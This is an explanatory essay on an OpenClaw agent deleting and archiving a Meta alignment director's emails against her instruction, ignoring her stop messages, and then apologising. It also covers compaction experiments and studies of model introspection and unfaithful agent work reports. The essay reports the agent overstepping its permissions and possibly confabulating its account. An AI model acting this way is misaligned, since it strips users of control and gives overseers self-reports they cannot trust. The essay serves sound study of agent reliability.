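# OpenClaw's apology to Summer Yue: what an AI agent's admission and promise are worth

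## What happened to Summer Yue's inbox, and what did the agent say afterwards?

In February 2026 an AI agent running on a program called OpenClaw trashed and archived emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose field is making AI systems act as people intend. Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would delete and then wait. After shutting it down, she asked whether it remembered her instruction. It replied that it did, that it had violated the instruction, and that it was sorry and it would not happen again. Yue described the incident on X on 23 February, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted her posts on his blog the same day. Her first post had close to 10 million views less than two weeks later, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

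When a person apologises in words like these, the listener usually learns that the person knows what they did, and gets some reason to expect better next time. It is much less clear what anyone learns when the words come from a language model. Yue's case is a good one to examine because she published some of the commands the agent ran as well as what it wrote afterwards.

### Yue, OpenClaw and some terms

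*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Yue came to Meta as part of the deal that brought in Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang to lead the new laboratory. OpenClaw is not a Meta product, and Çıtak adds that in mid-February Meta had banned its employees from using it over security concerns. Yue ran her copy on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the emails as personal.

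Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) traces it through the names Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot to the present one, which dates from 30 January 2026. By mid-February, about 600 people had contributed code, the project had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and handing the project to a foundation. Tidying email was a prominent use of the program, and the first sentence on its website, which Ahmed quotes, begins "Clears your inbox". Steinberger had warned that the tool was unfinished.

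An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a command line, so that it can act as well as write. OpenClaw supplies the connections and the user chooses the model. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults, with models from Google and OpenAI among the alternatives. The user writes to the agent in an ordinary chat app, and the model produces either an answer or a command. OpenClaw runs each command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, and this can go on for hours with nobody watching.

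Everything in that loop has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the program's maintainers, describes a window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The user's orders share that space with the agent's commands and their results, which in Yue's case meant email. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw performs compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary and, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* page explains, leaves the recent messages as they are. The full conversation, including commands and results, stays on disk in a session log, but the model now works from the summary instead of the older messages.

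A standing instruction is a user's rule about how to do a task, which stays in force until the user withdraws it. Yue had typed hers into the chat, where compaction may drop such instructions. The alternative is to put the instruction in a memory file, a text file on disk where the agent keeps notes for later sessions. OpenClaw loads its main memory file, MEMORY.md, whenever a session starts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the model retains only what has been saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state".

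### From the toy inbox to the real one

For some weeks Yue had tried the agent on what she called her toy inbox, a small account where a mistake would do little harm. The agent went through the mail, proposed what to archive or delete, and waited for her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that these small tasks gained her trust. OpenClaw's behaviour depends partly on text files of general instructions, and as a further precaution before the incident, she had deleted every line she could find in hers that told the agent to be proactive.

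Then she moved on to the real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already in the middle of archiving old mail in some of her other accounts. "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete," she wrote, "don't action until I tell you to." (The post that went viral shortens this to "confirm before acting".)

The agent did not wait. Yue posted a screenshot of the chat, in WhatsApp or a similar app, that shows a series of commands from the agent between her own messages. Willison describes the image as showing an inbox search capped at twenty results and several lines that begin with a # sign. On a command line, that sign marks a comment, which the computer ignores, so these lines are the model's own notes on what the commands were for. One begins "Nuclear option" and proposes to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", apart from messages on a keep list.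 Another is about finding whatever old mail was left and deleting all of it, and a third tells the agent to repeat the process until no old mail remains.

These comments are better evidence about the deletion than the later apology, because the agent produced them while it was deleting and not in answer to an accusation. They suggest that it was purging old mail in batches, with exceptions. None of the comments that Willison transcribes mentions approval or Yue.

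At 6:00 PM she asked, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, and she could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and killed all the processes there. Tom's Hardware reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded reaction to the word "stop" sent by itself, which none of her four messages did.

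The date of the incident is uncertain. Willison's description of the screenshot gives clock times but no day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates the incident to 23 February, but that is the day her posts appeared. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* says she posted "over the weekend", while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says Monday. Both are right, because the link preserved in Willison's *Quoting Summer Yue* (2026) is to a post made at 07:34 UTC on Monday 23 February, which was late on Sunday evening in California. The time can be worked out from the post's number in the link, since X encodes the time of posting in each number.

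### The question and the reply

With the agent running again, Yue confronted it. "I asked you to not action on anything until I approve," she wrote, "do you remember that?" She added that it seemed to have been deleting her emails without her approval, and that she could not stop it until she killed the processes.

Her message matters a good deal for judging the agent's apology. Someone who knew nothing about the previous hour could learn from it what the rule was, that the agent had broken it, and how the episode had ended. She also phrased it as a reproach and included a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the expected answer.

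The reply, as The Daily Star quotes it, is a self-report, meaning anything an agent says about its own actions, reasons, memory or future conduct. Much of it is an admission, a self-report in which the agent says that it did something wrong. It makes five separate claims:

1. It remembers the rule. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."
2. It trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The reply has "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails from your inbox", and adds that it did so without showing Yue the plan or getting her OK.
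3. That was wrong, because "it directly broke the rule you'd set". The agent also told Yue that she was right to be upset.
4. It has written a hard rule into memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute".
5. It won't happen again. These words come at the very end, straight after "I'm sorry."

The agent's claims have to be checked in different ways. The mailbox or the session log would show what it did to the emails, and MEMORY.md would show whether the new rule is there. If Yue's account of her instruction is accurate, the deletion was wrong, but she had already said that herself, so the agent's agreement adds little. Its claim to remember is harder to check because it depends on what information the model had and when. The promise is about future behavior, so no existing record can confirm it.

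Some of the reply goes beyond what Yue had just typed. She had written of "deleting", while the agent distinguished trashing from archiving and gave a rough number. It also referred to a "plan", although she had asked for suggestions. These additions are the parts most likely to have come from something other than her question, such as the session summary or the recent commands that compaction leaves in place. They could also be plausible elaboration, and the wording alone does not show which.

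Some reports give a little more detail about the new rule. Tom's Hardware names MEMORY.md as the file that the agent edited, and VelvetShark gives an additional line, "No autonomous bulk operations". Çıtak describes the rule in similar terms. None of the three gives a source for the file's contents, and the extra wording may just be another part of the agent's chat message.

### Yue's explanation

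Yue wrote that the workflow had been fine on the toy inbox, but the real one "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Someone on X asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives her reply as: "Rookie mistake tbh. Turns out alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment." She said she had become overconfident after weeks of success on the toy inbox.

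The explanation fits what OpenClaw's documentation describes. VelvetShark, who knows the code as a maintainer, accepts it and classifies the case as one where instructions "only existed in conversation". It would also explain why the weeks of testing gave no warning, since a large inbox fills a context window and a toy one does not.

Yue stated this explanation as fact but did not document it. TechCrunch's report, as summarised in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, says more cautiously that she "believes" the volume of data triggered compaction. She may have checked the session log on her Mac mini, which should have shown whether a compaction took place and what the summary kept. But she published screenshots of a chat, and the coverage quotes nothing from the log.

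The explanation also has a gap, which Yue pointed out herself. She had asked the agent for suggestions and told it not to act. If it lost only the ban on acting, it would still have had the request for suggestions and no order to delete anything. Another X user guessed that some other instruction was urging the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed the ones she could find: "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." Another possible explanation is the archiving job already under way in her other accounts. If the summary kept that job but blurred the terms on which she had added the new inbox, the agent may have treated her real mail as part of the same job. Tom's Hardware leans this way when it writes that the agent carried on with its main task. This is a reasonable guess, but only the log could confirm it.

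### What the record rests on

All the published accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. PoweredbyAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026), a copy of the TechCrunch story, calls the images of the ignored stop messages "receipts". They show what she typed, when she typed it, and that more commands followed, but they don't show the inbox before and after. A commenter at Tom's Hardware suspected, without offering evidence, that someone had posted the exchange to generate buzz. Yue's account is consistent, and she had little to gain from a story that made her look careless in her own field, but it is still one person's account.

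The incident databases add no independent evidence. The AI Incident Database created its entry in June 2026 from a single Business Insider report. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is labelled "AI generated".

As a result, nobody outside knows how much mail was involved. The AI Incident Database reports only an attempt to delete emails (its title uses the words "Reportedly Tried to Delete"). The OECD, The Daily Star and Windows Central report that the agent deleted hundreds. Çıtak says more than 200 but gives no source for the figure. Goldman, Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware say it targeted the entire inbox, as did Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, when she discussed the case on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

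If the agent's reply and Yue's complaint are even roughly accurate, "tried to delete" understates what happened. "Entire inbox" is probably an overstatement, because the broadest command Willison transcribes spared everything after 15 February and everything on the keep list, and Yue stopped the process early. "Hundreds" is the most believable of the three, but it is the agent's own word. No published count comes from the mailbox itself, so news stories that report "hundreds" as fact may well be repeating the agent's admission, in which case they can't be used to check it.

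It is also unclear whether Yue got the emails back. The commands targeted a Gmail account, and Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days before erasing them. Archiving only removes a message from the inbox, so she had a fair chance of recovering most of the emails if she acted in time. The coverage refers freely to deletion and loss but does not report whether she recovered them.

The model is unknown too. OpenClaw works with many models, so the reply can't be taken as typical of Claude, Llama or any other. The version of OpenClaw is also unknown. VelvetShark notes that the developers fixed several compaction bugs in late February 2026 and advises users to run version 2026.2.23 or later. Yue's agent may have had one of those bugs, in which case the loss of her instruction was partly an ordinary software fault.

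### How the press presented the apology

Much of the coverage focused on Yue and the irony of her job rather than on what the agent had told her. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* describes her as "supposedly the person at the company" who keeps powerful AI tools from going rogue. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her as "frantically pleading with the preoccupied bot". Goldman and Ahmed don't mention the apology, and Ahmed uses the case to ask who is responsible when an agent does damage.

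The outlets that reported the apology mostly accepted what it said. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that OpenClaw acknowledged its mistake, apologised and made a promise. Tom's Hardware calls the bot "contrite". Gizmodo compares it to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and says the bot remembered the order and "violated" it anyway. In that version the agent knowingly defied the order, which is far more alarming than Yue's account, in which the agent lost the instruction.

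Other writers described the reply as a repair. VelvetShark writes, "The agent fixed itself. Too late", but warns a few lines later in the same guide that "Prompts aren't enforcement". Çıtak goes further and gets the order of events wrong, writing that the agent recognised its error after some 200 emails, wrote itself a new rule and then stopped. According to Yue, the agent stopped because she killed the processes, and the admission came afterwards, when she asked for it.

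The Daily Star has the fullest text of the exchange and one of the clearer explanations of compaction. It prints the agent's "Yes, I remember", and some paragraphs later explains that the agent had been working from a compressed history "which no longer contained the rule". It does not comment on how the agent's statement fits with that explanation.

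## Could the agent remember an instruction it had lost?

Yue said that compaction had removed her instruction, but when she asked the agent, it said it remembered the instruction. These statements can both be true because they concern different moments. Yue was describing the model's context window while it was deleting her mail. The agent replied later, after she had killed the processes and typed the rule out again. A language model produces each reply from the text in its context window at that moment, so the rule could be missing during the deletions and present when the agent answered her.

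The answer depends on which text the model had at each point. Nobody has published that text, but the way OpenClaw handles long conversations narrows the possibilities.

### How OpenClaw compacts a conversation

Compaction normally starts at a threshold. OpenClaw's *Session Management Deep Dive*, as it stood in late February 2026, gives the condition as

contextTokens > contextWindow − reserveTokens

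where the reserve is space that the program holds back for prompts and the model's next output. By default the reserve is at least 20,000 tokens. With a window of 200,000 tokens, compaction would start after a turn that took the conversation past 180,000. It can also start with an error: if the conversation has already outgrown the window, the model returns an overflow error, and OpenClaw compacts and tries again.

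Before a threshold compaction, the agent gets a chance to take notes. When the conversation comes within 4,000 tokens of the threshold (at 176,000 in this example), OpenClaw sends the model a hidden message telling it to write anything of lasting value to disk. The model chooses what to save, and the notes usually go into a file named after the day's date, not into MEMORY.md. This "memory flush" runs once per compaction. VelvetShark warns that the error route skips the flush altogether, and that a single large tool result can carry the conversation past the threshold before the flush starts. An agent paging through a big inbox receives many large tool results.

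A model then writes the summary, using a prompt from Pi, the agent software embedded in OpenClaw. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt, which has fixed headings for the summary, including the goal, the progress so far and the next steps. Under another heading, "Constraints & Preferences", the model should list any that the user mentioned, or write "(none)". Yue's rule belonged there, so if the model left it out, it failed to follow the template.

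OpenClaw saves the summary in the session log and keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens of the conversation word for word. From then on, the model receives the summary, those recent messages and some files from disk. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week laboratory study of six OpenClaw agents, lists the files inserted on every turn: the agent's operating instructions, its notes on tools, persona and user, a checklist for background tasks and, in private chats, MEMORY.md. The daily notes are not among them. The default operating instructions tell the agent to read the notes for today and yesterday when a session starts, and it can look up older ones with a search tool, but it may not do either. In practice, Shapira and colleagues found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable".

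A rule can therefore be saved on disk and still be missing from the model's context. If the flush saved Yue's rule, the rule probably went into that day's notes, and the agent would have had to look it up before it began deleting.

Killing the processes would not have brought the rule back. OpenClaw rebuilds the model's context from the session log, starting with the latest summary. OpenClaw's listed triggers for a new session are a reset command from the user, the daily reset (4 AM by default), and an idle period if the user has set one. A restart is not among them. If Yue continued in the same chat, the model probably had the summary, its own latest commands, the four messages she had sent while it was deleting, and her new question. That would explain how its reply could include details she had not supplied.

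Other users had lost instructions in the same way. *CLAWVM* (Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) cites several public bug reports and practitioners' accounts of rules disappearing after summarisation. It concludes that in OpenClaw and similar programs "no mechanism guarantees that critical state survives".

OpenClaw has changed the procedure since February. According to its November 2026 documentation, when a history is too long to fit, OpenClaw now reserves a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages. It also uses ordinary code, rather than a model, to compile a record that quotes recent user messages, and adds this record after the summary. These changes should make a loss like Yue's less likely. According to the same page, though, older details and pending requests may still drop out of the model's context when a summary is inadequate.

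### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues rebuilt Yue's situation to measure how often compaction leads to deletions the user hasn't approved. Since her model is unknown, they used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It ran the agent and wrote the summaries, using the Pi prompt.

The agent had five tools, which let it list, read, delete and send emails and search the user's contacts. When it called the delete tool, the message went to the trash without any check outside the model. The mailbox held 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens in total, most of them from the published email archive of the energy company Enron. The researchers set compaction to start at 100,000 tokens, so the agent could not read the whole inbox without triggering it.

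The opening request was to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". A script then sent the user's replies, which urged the agent to keep going and gave the number of messages it had not yet listed. None of these replies approved a deletion.

The researchers ran this 20 times with different random seeds, producing 20 summaries. They then ran five sessions from each summary, 100 in total, each continuing with a different message, such as "Continue." or "Keep working." Finally, they repeated those 100 sessions but restated the rule in the first message after compaction.

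| Condition | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| After compaction | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| After compaction, rule lost from the summary | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| After compaction, rule kept in the summary | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| After compaction, rule restated by the user | 100 | 13 | 13% |

Sessions in which the summary had lost the rule were more than four times as likely to end in a deletion. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because the 25 sessions that kept the rule come from just five summaries, and the 100 sessions without a deletion before compaction come from 20 runs. Summaries that kept the rule may also have been better in other ways. The comparison with the restated rule is cleaner, because only the rule was added, while the summaries, the mailbox and the continuation messages stayed the same. Restating the rule cut the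 number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

It is harder to say how much of the problem compaction itself caused, because the agent was also further into the job by then and the experiment included no runs that went past 100,000 tokens with the full history in place. Some of the 30 might have deleted mail even without compaction.

Yue could not explain why an agent she had asked only for suggestions deleted anything at all, but the session that Wang and colleagues use as their illustration helps explain it. The summary in that session dropped the ban and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When told to continue, the agent deleted ten emails. The same thing could easily have happened to Yue, since Tom's Hardware reported that an archiving job was already under way.

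The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where the rule was gone. It sometimes deleted emails even with the rule in view. In one of the 13 failures after the user had restated the rule, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same turn, and it ended up deleting eight emails.

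These results show that the failure Yue described can happen with nearly the same instruction and the same summary prompt. They come from one model in one setup, so the percentages don't estimate what her agent was likely to do.

### How often a summary keeps the user's rule

The inbox experiment was the starting point for a larger test. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules of the kind users give, including one close to Yue's ("show me what you're about to do and wait for my go-ahead"). They inserted each rule into 50 long conversations from each of three settings, compacted the conversations, and had another model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The model's verdicts matched a human checker's on all 50 summaries sampled. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average.

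The average hides large differences between summarising models and settings:

| Summarising model and prompt | Agent using tools | Online research | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |

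The GPT-5.4-mini figures come from fewer trials and from conversations of 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini did far better than the other models with OpenClaw's prompt, except in ordinary chat. The chat conversations were assembled from many separate ones, which probably made them unusually hard to summarise.

Length also made a big difference. In tool-using conversations of 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept up to about 90% of the rules, but the share fell as the conversations grew. The summaries hardly got longer. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 530 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and about 630 for one of 100,000. The size of Yue's real inbox may therefore have both triggered compaction and made the summary less likely to include her one-sentence instruction, because there was far more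 material to summarise.

Earlier rules were also more likely to be lost. In the tool-using conversations, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of rules from the user's first message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 80% from the last message before compaction. Yue gave her rule before the agent began reading the inbox, so a great deal of email probably came after it before the window filled up.

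Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. Starting it with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24% to 38% in the same setting. Repeating the rule also helped, though most of the gain came within ten repetitions. Telling the summariser to preserve every rule from the user raised retention in ordinary chat from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. The researchers also collected 126 rules that people had written in real software projects, and no method kept more than 29% of them. The researchers propose storing rules separately from the summary.

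A further test measured the model's behaviour instead of the wording of summaries, using six of the rules and letting the model use tools freely. The model complied 73% of the time when the rule was somewhere in a full, uncompacted history. After compaction it complied 32% of the time, barely above the 28% for conversations that had never contained the rule. When the researchers placed the rule directly after the summary, compliance rose to almost 100%. Compaction caused most of the drop in compliance, but the model was already less likely to follow a rule buried in a long conversation.

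### Where "Yes, I remember" could have come from

There are at least three ways in which Yue's agent could have come to write that sentence, and each implies a different failure.

**The rule was in the context all along, and the agent broke it.** In that case "I remember" is accurate and Yue's explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. The results above show that this can happen. In two sessions the agent deleted mail although the summary had kept the rule, and in 13 it did so just after the user had repeated the rule. Saving the rule to a file would then have been a doubtful remedy, since the model already had the rule and broke it. (The discussion of the promise covers how well agents obey rules in their memory files.) Of the three possibilities, only this one fits Gizmodo's version, in which the bot remembered the order and violated it anyway. Even then, finding the rule in the context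 would not show that the model took it into account and overrode it.

The session log could confirm this explanation or rule it out. OpenClaw records each compaction as a separate entry in the log, with the summary, the size of the conversation beforehand and a pointer to the first message it kept. Someone with the file could find the first command that trashed an email and check whether the rule was in the summary or the messages the model had at that point. If no compaction came before that command, compaction did not cause the deletions. The log should also help show when Yue's stop messages reached the model. If the model had "Do not do that" in its context and then issued another trash command, it disobeyed a plain instruction, even if compaction had removed the original one.

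**The agent may have lost the rule and looked it up after Yue's question.** It would then have remembered the rule as a person remembers an appointment after checking a diary. It could have found the rule in the day's notes, if the memory flush had saved it there. Because it could run commands on Yue's computer, it could also have opened the session log, which keeps the original message after compaction. In either case, the rule would have been on disk during the deletions, but the agent would have failed to retrieve it until Yue complained.

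The evidence for this would be a search or file-reading command in the log, between her question and the reply, that returned the rule. The Daily Star's text of the exchange shows no such command. But it also shows no command that edits the memory file, an edit the agent said it had made, so the absence means little. VelvetShark believes nobody ever wrote the rule to a file, which would exclude the notes as a source but not the log. He bases this on Yue's account and cites no files from her machine.

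Yue's message stated the rule and complained that the agent had broken it, so a model that had received nothing else could have answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If the reply was produced this way, it isn't evidence of what happened in the hour before. The agent might have lost the rule during compaction, as Yue thought, or something else might have gone wrong, and the reply would be the same.

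No single log entry would prove that the agent got the rule from Yue's question, but the log could support this by ruling out other sources, if the summary lacked the rule and the agent looked nothing up before answering. A rerun would be a stronger test. Someone with the log and access to the same model could restore the context as it was just before Yue's question and ask an open question instead, such as what she had told the agent to do with this inbox. They would have to ask many times because a model's answers vary. If the agent could state the rule only when the question contained it, then it got the rule from the question.

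The explanations can also overlap. A summary might have kept part of the rule, such as that the user wanted to see suggestions, and Yue's question might have supplied the rest. The model may also be unable to tell where its "yes" came from, a problem of introspection that the next section covers.

### How far the evidence goes without the log

The likelihood of Yue's explanation depends heavily on how good the summariser was, and Yue never published which model she was using. In the inbox experiment, 28 of the 30 sessions in which the agent deleted mail had lost the rule, which would make her explanation about 93% likely if her agent behaved the same way. But GPT-5.4-mini, with the same prompt, kept 88% of the rules in tool-using conversations. Suppose that Yue's model summarised that well and otherwise behaved like the agent in the experiment. Out of 1,000 sessions, 116 would lose the rule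 and about 43 of those would delete mail, while 884 would keep the rule and about 71 of those would delete mail. Most of the deletions would then come from agents that still had the rule. This calculation is only rough, because it combines two different experiments.

Her explanation is still the most plausible one. She gave the rule once, in chat, ahead of a very large amount of email, and Wang and colleagues found that rules tend to disappear under those conditions. The agent's "Yes, I remember" is no reason to doubt her, because her question contained the rule and is enough to account for the answer. For the same reason, the answer can't support the more alarming explanation that the agent knew the rule and ignored it. Supporting that would take evidence that the rule was in the context when the deletions began.

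## When a model admits a fault, does it know what it did?

"I violated it" reads like a memory. Yue's question alone could have produced those words, but the agent may also have had some knowledge of its own. Whether it had any depends on how a language model writes such a sentence and what information it has at the time.

### How a model produces an admission

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and the program picks one on that basis. For a reply made up of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is

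P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

Events in the inbox can affect the model's reply only through the traces they left in the context. Training determines how likely each possible reply is, given that context. Developers train a model first on vast amounts of human writing, in which apologies often follow accusations, and later on people's ratings of its answers. An apology is therefore a likely reply to an accusation, even when the accusation is wrong.

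An agent whose context still holds its commands and their results can report what it did by reading them, much as a stranger could.

The one other possible source is the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at each token as it processes text. Computation at later tokens can draw on the activations at earlier ones, so a model explaining one of its commands might make some use of the internal state that produced the command. Introspection here means a model's ability to report such internal states, as opposed to inferring them from the text before it. Compaction restricts introspection because once the program has replaced a message with a summary, the model no longer has the activations it computed on that message. If Yue's agent decided before a compaction to delete her mail, any later account of that decision was a reconstruction.

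The agent's reply to Yue covered its actions and its memory. It gave no reason for deleting the mail, but users often ask for a reason, and agents usually give one. The evidence about actions, reasons and memory differs a great deal, so each needs separate treatment.

### Reports of acts

Agents can report their actions accurately, since they often have the record in front of them, but they frequently make mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers and compared them with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six, then reported 14 pending items when the directory listing showed ten. The "hundreds" in the reply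 to Yue is also a count, and it is unreliable unless the agent went through its commands and added up the emails before answering.

Yang and colleagues also collected 395 claims that agents had taken back or corrected after a user challenged them. For 339 of these, the records were good enough to establish what was wrong with the original claim. So an agent's admission about what it did can be well founded. But the collection does not show how often agents admit to things they haven't done, because the researchers started from reports already classed as inaccurate and kept the cases where the agent conceded.

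### Reports of reasons

A log shows which commands ran, but it may not show why the model produced them. People are unreliable about their own reasons. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that had demonstrably not caused those choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar result for models. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, the models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

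Some experiments suggest that models have a degree of self-knowledge. In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a model did this better than another model with the same information about it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the models needed special training for this, and that a model could succeed by simulating what it would do, without inspecting any internal state. In another test, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

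The best-known experiments on introspection are in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. He notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations, and that it's impossible to tell introspection from invention through conversation alone. He therefore altered the models' activations directly, so he knew what a correct report would contain.

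To do this, he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave him a pattern that represented the word. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its processing, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported and identified the injected thought before the word had influenced its output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never reported one.

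The result depended heavily on the explanation the model was given beforehand. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, but only two of 50 answers suggested introspection. Users who ask an agent about a mistake give it no such explanation.

Another of Lindsey's tests resembles Yue's situation. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the forced answer, the model often said it had meant the word and made up an explanation for why it had come to mind. Injecting the pattern later, during the question, had no similar effect.

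This shows that a model's answer about whether it meant something can depend on its earlier internal state, not only on the transcript. Even then, the model can make up the reason it gives, so an agent that explains its error fluently may have no access to the cause.

### The dispute in 2026

Later work has supported both sides. Macar and Li Yang, whom Lindsey helped to advise, tested models whose weights anyone can download. The models detected injected concepts at modest rates, with no false alarms. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked this ability, which appeared during the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed, disturbed the model's internal states at different positions, and found that the model's reports followed the disturbance. It concludes that the model processes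 information about its own state before answering, a functional kind of self-monitoring.

Singh and colleagues doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. Altering a model's activations puts it in an unusual state, so "something is odd" and "someone has altered my activations" are true in the same trials. To separate the two claims, the researchers added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models frequently reported this as tampering with their activations, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have detected that something was odd without being able to tell what.

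They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models, so the models could have predicted the labels without any access to their internal states.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They reproduced Lindsey's detection result in large open models, but found that a model could notice an anomaly without reliably being able to say what it was. Such limited awareness would be a poor basis for explaining a mistake.

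Even a high score on an introspection test may be weak evidence that a model has general access to its own workings. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, was right 89.6% of the time at the most favourable settings, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier reading the model's activations scored 99.1%, and it also beat chance on a network with random, untrained weights. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so finding it does not require general access. The model's score also fell to 37.7% when the researchers applied the disturbance at a different layer of the network.

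The two sides disagree more about what to call the data than about the data itself. The evidence that some models can sometimes detect a change in their internal state is now fairly strong, but the evidence that they can identify the change is weaker. None of these experiments tests whether an agent can correctly explain why it ran a particular command during ordinary work, which is what a user like Yue would need. In ordinary work, researchers haven't injected a change, so there is usually no known cause to compare the agent's answer with. An agent's stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis that the log may support or rule out.

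### Reports of memory

Someone who says "I remember" claims that the information is available now and that it comes from an earlier time. The information was certainly available, because Yue had just typed it. It is more doubtful that a model can keep track of where information came from.

*XYEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which the user made a misleading suggestion. Agents presented an idea as their own ("I think…") more than twice as often with the suggestion as without it, which suggests that they often adopted the user's idea and then described it as theirs. In Lindsey's forced-answer test, the model showed a related confusion when it accepted a word he had supplied. If Yue's agent took the rule from her question and described it as a memory, it made a similar mistake.

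### Apologies for things that never happened

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, showed that ChatGPT would apologise for things it had not done. In a new conversation, she told it that it had urged her start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. It apologised and explained that it had relied too much on "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It also apologised for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park, where it said mitigation was already under way. Shane concludes that apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are meaningless because the model is only continuing an improvised scene.

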